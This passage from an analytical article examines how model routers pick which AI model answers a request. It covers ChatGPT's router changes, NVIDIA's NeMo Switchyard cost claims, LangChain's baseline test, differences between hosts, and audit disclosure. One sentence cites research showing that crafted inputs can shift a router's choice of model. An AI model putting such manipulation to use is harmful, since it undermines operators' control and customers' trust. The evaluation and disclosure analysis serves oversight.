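The router had also handled some sensitive conversations. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which ChatGPT could switch to a model designed to take extra care when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decided message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

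According to The Decoder, the December change also removed this safety feature for Free and Go users. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks.

The practical loss may have been smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI had already stopped sending these conversations to reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October 2025 made GPT-5 Instant perform as well as GPT-5 Thinking when users showed signs of distress. ChatGPT then began sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model, so that help would arrive sooner. A free user in distress therefore probably got an answer from an Instant model both before and after the December change. The claim that such answers were as good as a reasoning model's rests on OpenAI's own tests, and the October note contains no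 scores.

### How ChatGPT chooses a model now

Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company moved it into a settings menu in March 2026. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for individual subscribers on Plus and the more expensive Pro plan. OpenAI gave no reason in the note, which did not cover business accounts. ChatGPT can still switch models on Plus and Pro for safety purposes.

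Since October 2026, the model in ordinary chats has depended mainly on the user's plan. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, while Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users get GPT-6 Sol. Paying users choose how much reasoning they want, and the highest option, called Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra. Fixed defaults and manual choices have therefore largely replaced the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5.

OpenAI still makes some choices on users' behalf. In July 2026, it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as the fallback for people who reached a usage limit, but didn't list it in the menu. In October, it warned that some default presets in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, might switch from GPT-6.1 Sol with less reasoning to GPT-6.1 Terra.

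The operator can also change the quality of an answer without changing the model. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because, it wrote, "users prefer faster responses". It also unintentionally reduced the thinking time for Extended, the setting people choose for difficult questions, and restored it on 4 February. For more than three weeks, Extended users got less thinking time under the same model name and setting.

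### NVIDIA's claim for NeMo Switchyard

In August 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA released NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library for routing an agent's model calls. In the announcement, NVIDIA reports "frontier-level accuracy" on internal benchmarks at nearly one-third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Business Standard points out that this is the company's own measurement, not an independent audit. The text of the announcement doesn't name the benchmarks or give the number of tasks or an accuracy figure.

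It also doesn't specify which of Switchyard's several routers produced the result. NVIDIA describes one that reacts to errors and other signs of what stage a coding agent has reached, and another that starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one if a judge detects trouble. A third, the prefill router, learns from outcomes. NVIDIA trains it on accuracy labels to predict each model's chance of answering a request correctly, using a language model's internal state after reading the request. Success with one of these routers would be weak evidence that the others work.

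*Who Decides Which Model Runs?* (Patience, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the benchmark. It is an analysis for Futurum, a research firm that works with technology companies, including some covered in the article. From NVIDIA's chart, Patience puts the cost at about $180 with Opus alone, $95 when Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small NVIDIA model, shared the work, and $72 when two more open models were added. Task completion stayed roughly the same. On those figures, the largest pool cost 40% as much as Opus alone, and adding Nemotron produced $85 of the $108 saving.

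Patience also criticises the baseline, because no team that cares about costs would use Opus 4.8 for every step. A customer would need to know how well the small model performed alone, and how well a random mix of the two models would have performed.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in which model the router chooses, because it supplies the router, one of the models and the chips that many of the models run on. Patience argues that whoever controls the choice of model also controls which hardware runs it, and that small models running on customers' own NVIDIA machines keep business away from rival chips in the cloud. Developers can choose their own pool of models and inspect the code, so NVIDIA doesn't set the objective as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. But many developers may never change the default settings, and Patience recommends watching what those defaults favour.

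### A partner's test with the missing baseline

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tested Switchyard as an NVIDIA partner and published the comparison missing from NVIDIA's headline claim. *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026) used 145 tasks, including customer support, incident investigation and office workflows. Every task started with Nemotron. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checked the agent's progress after each turn, and two bad verdicts in a row moved the task permanently to Opus 4.8.

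The last row of this table is calculated from their figures:

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 only | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Switchyard | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning only | 77.7% | $0.72 |
| Random mix at Switchyard's cost | 79.5% | $3.00 |

The router cut costs by 74%, but failures rose from 14% of tasks to 20%. Sending 21% of tasks to Opus at random would have cost the same and scored only half a point lower, a difference of less than one task in 145. Tangedipalli and Singh report that accuracy varied by about 2.7 points between runs, so the test doesn't show that the router chose tasks better than chance. They also acknowledge that they can't say it beat Nemotron alone.

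NVIDIA's announcement includes the 74% saving and the six-point loss of accuracy but leaves out Nemotron's result. Most of the saving comes from using a model that costs far less and does nearly as well on these tasks, but without that result, the router appears to be responsible for it.

The value of a completed task also matters more than the percentages suggest. Opus completed about 8.7 more tasks than the router for an extra $8.45, or 97 cents per additional task. The router completed about 3.3 more than Nemotron for an extra $2.28, or 68 cents per additional task. Taking these averages at face value, the router is the best choice only if a completed task is worth between 68 and 97 cents. A company that values a resolved support case at $5 would do better to use Opus for every case.

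Tangedipalli and Singh defend routing by arguing that a team doesn't know in advance which requests will be hard. This argument is reasonable for a harder workload, where the cheap model would fail more often, but they describe their own tasks as too easy for routing to show much benefit. They also found the cost hard to predict, as it ranged from $2.16 to $3.61 between runs with identical settings. The judge accounted for 21% of the spending.

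Other partners report smaller savings. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, routed between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.7 on its own FrontierCode benchmark. According to NVIDIA, the combination scored 50.6%, within 2.8 points of Opus 5, at about 28% lower cost. The score for Kimi K2.7 alone, the cheaper model, is again missing.

### Choosing between hosts of the same model

A router may also have to choose a host, because several companies can offer the same open model. Gateways such as OpenRouter pass a request to one of these companies. Price, speed and uptime are natural criteria for this choice because the gateway can measure them without inspecting the answer.

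These measures miss differences in quality because a host can deliver wrong answers as reliably as right ones. Two hosts can run the same published model differently. One might store the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, cut off long answers earlier, or mishandle the format the model uses to call tools. Any of these can lower the task success rate while the service stays fast and available.

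Suppose two hosts both answer 99.9% of requests:

| | Price per 100 tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Host A | $100 | 80 |
| Host B | $80 | 72 |

A router that selects only on price and uptime will choose Host B. This saves $20 but solves eight fewer tasks, a saving of $2.50 per additional failure. If a failure costs the customer more than that, Host A is the better choice, but the router has no information from which to learn this. A host could even gain traffic by running a worse copy of a model if that let it charge less.

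To detect the difference, a customer would have to run tasks with a verifier on each host. About 220 tasks per host would give an even chance of detecting an eight-point gap with 95% confidence. A two-point gap would take about 3,200 per host. Running the same tasks on both hosts can reduce these numbers.

Switchyard lets a team move a model to another provider without changing the routing integration, which NVIDIA presents as a convenience. But the success rates a router learned on the old host may not hold on the new one, and nothing in the request would show that the host had changed. The outcome table therefore needs a separate column for each combination of model and host.

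A router that compares listed prices can also choose the model that costs more per answer. A model priced at $1.00 per million tokens that writes 2,000 tokens costs 0.2 cents per answer, while one priced at $0.60 that writes 5,000 tokens costs 0.3 cents. A provider seeking traffic from such routers would benefit from a low rate and long answers, so the router needs to record the cost of each completed task.

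Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RerouteGuard* that crafted inputs can shift a router's decision, so users and third parties can influence the choice as well.

### What disclosure would let a customer check

A customer first needs to know which model handled each request. A useful record would also give the version, host, reasoning setting and cost, because the change to GPT-5.2's thinking time showed that the model's name is not enough. NVIDIA says Switchyard's server already logs the selected model, the reason for the choice, the tokens used and the delay. Patience argues that regulated companies also need lasting audit trails and a way to evaluate the whole pool, which Switchyard doesn't include. With a record for each request, a customer could check random samples of the answers, as an operator should after launch.

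The operator would also have to disclose the objective: what counts as success, who sets the cost weight, whether retention or revenue affects the choice, and whether the operator earns more from some models than others. OpenAI named some of the signals behind ChatGPT's router but not their weights, so users could not tell how it balanced correctness against other factors. Customers could partly check a stated objective against the logs. If an operator claims to route only on quality, but hard requests move to cheaper models whenever the service is busy, the claim is probably false.

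Someone who sells neither the router nor the models needs to verify published results, using tasks that the vendor didn't choose. The tests should count the router's own running costs, compare it with the cheapest model, the best single model and a random mix, and be repeated enough to show how much the results vary. An audit before deployment would still have to confirm that the chosen settings work on the customer's own requests.
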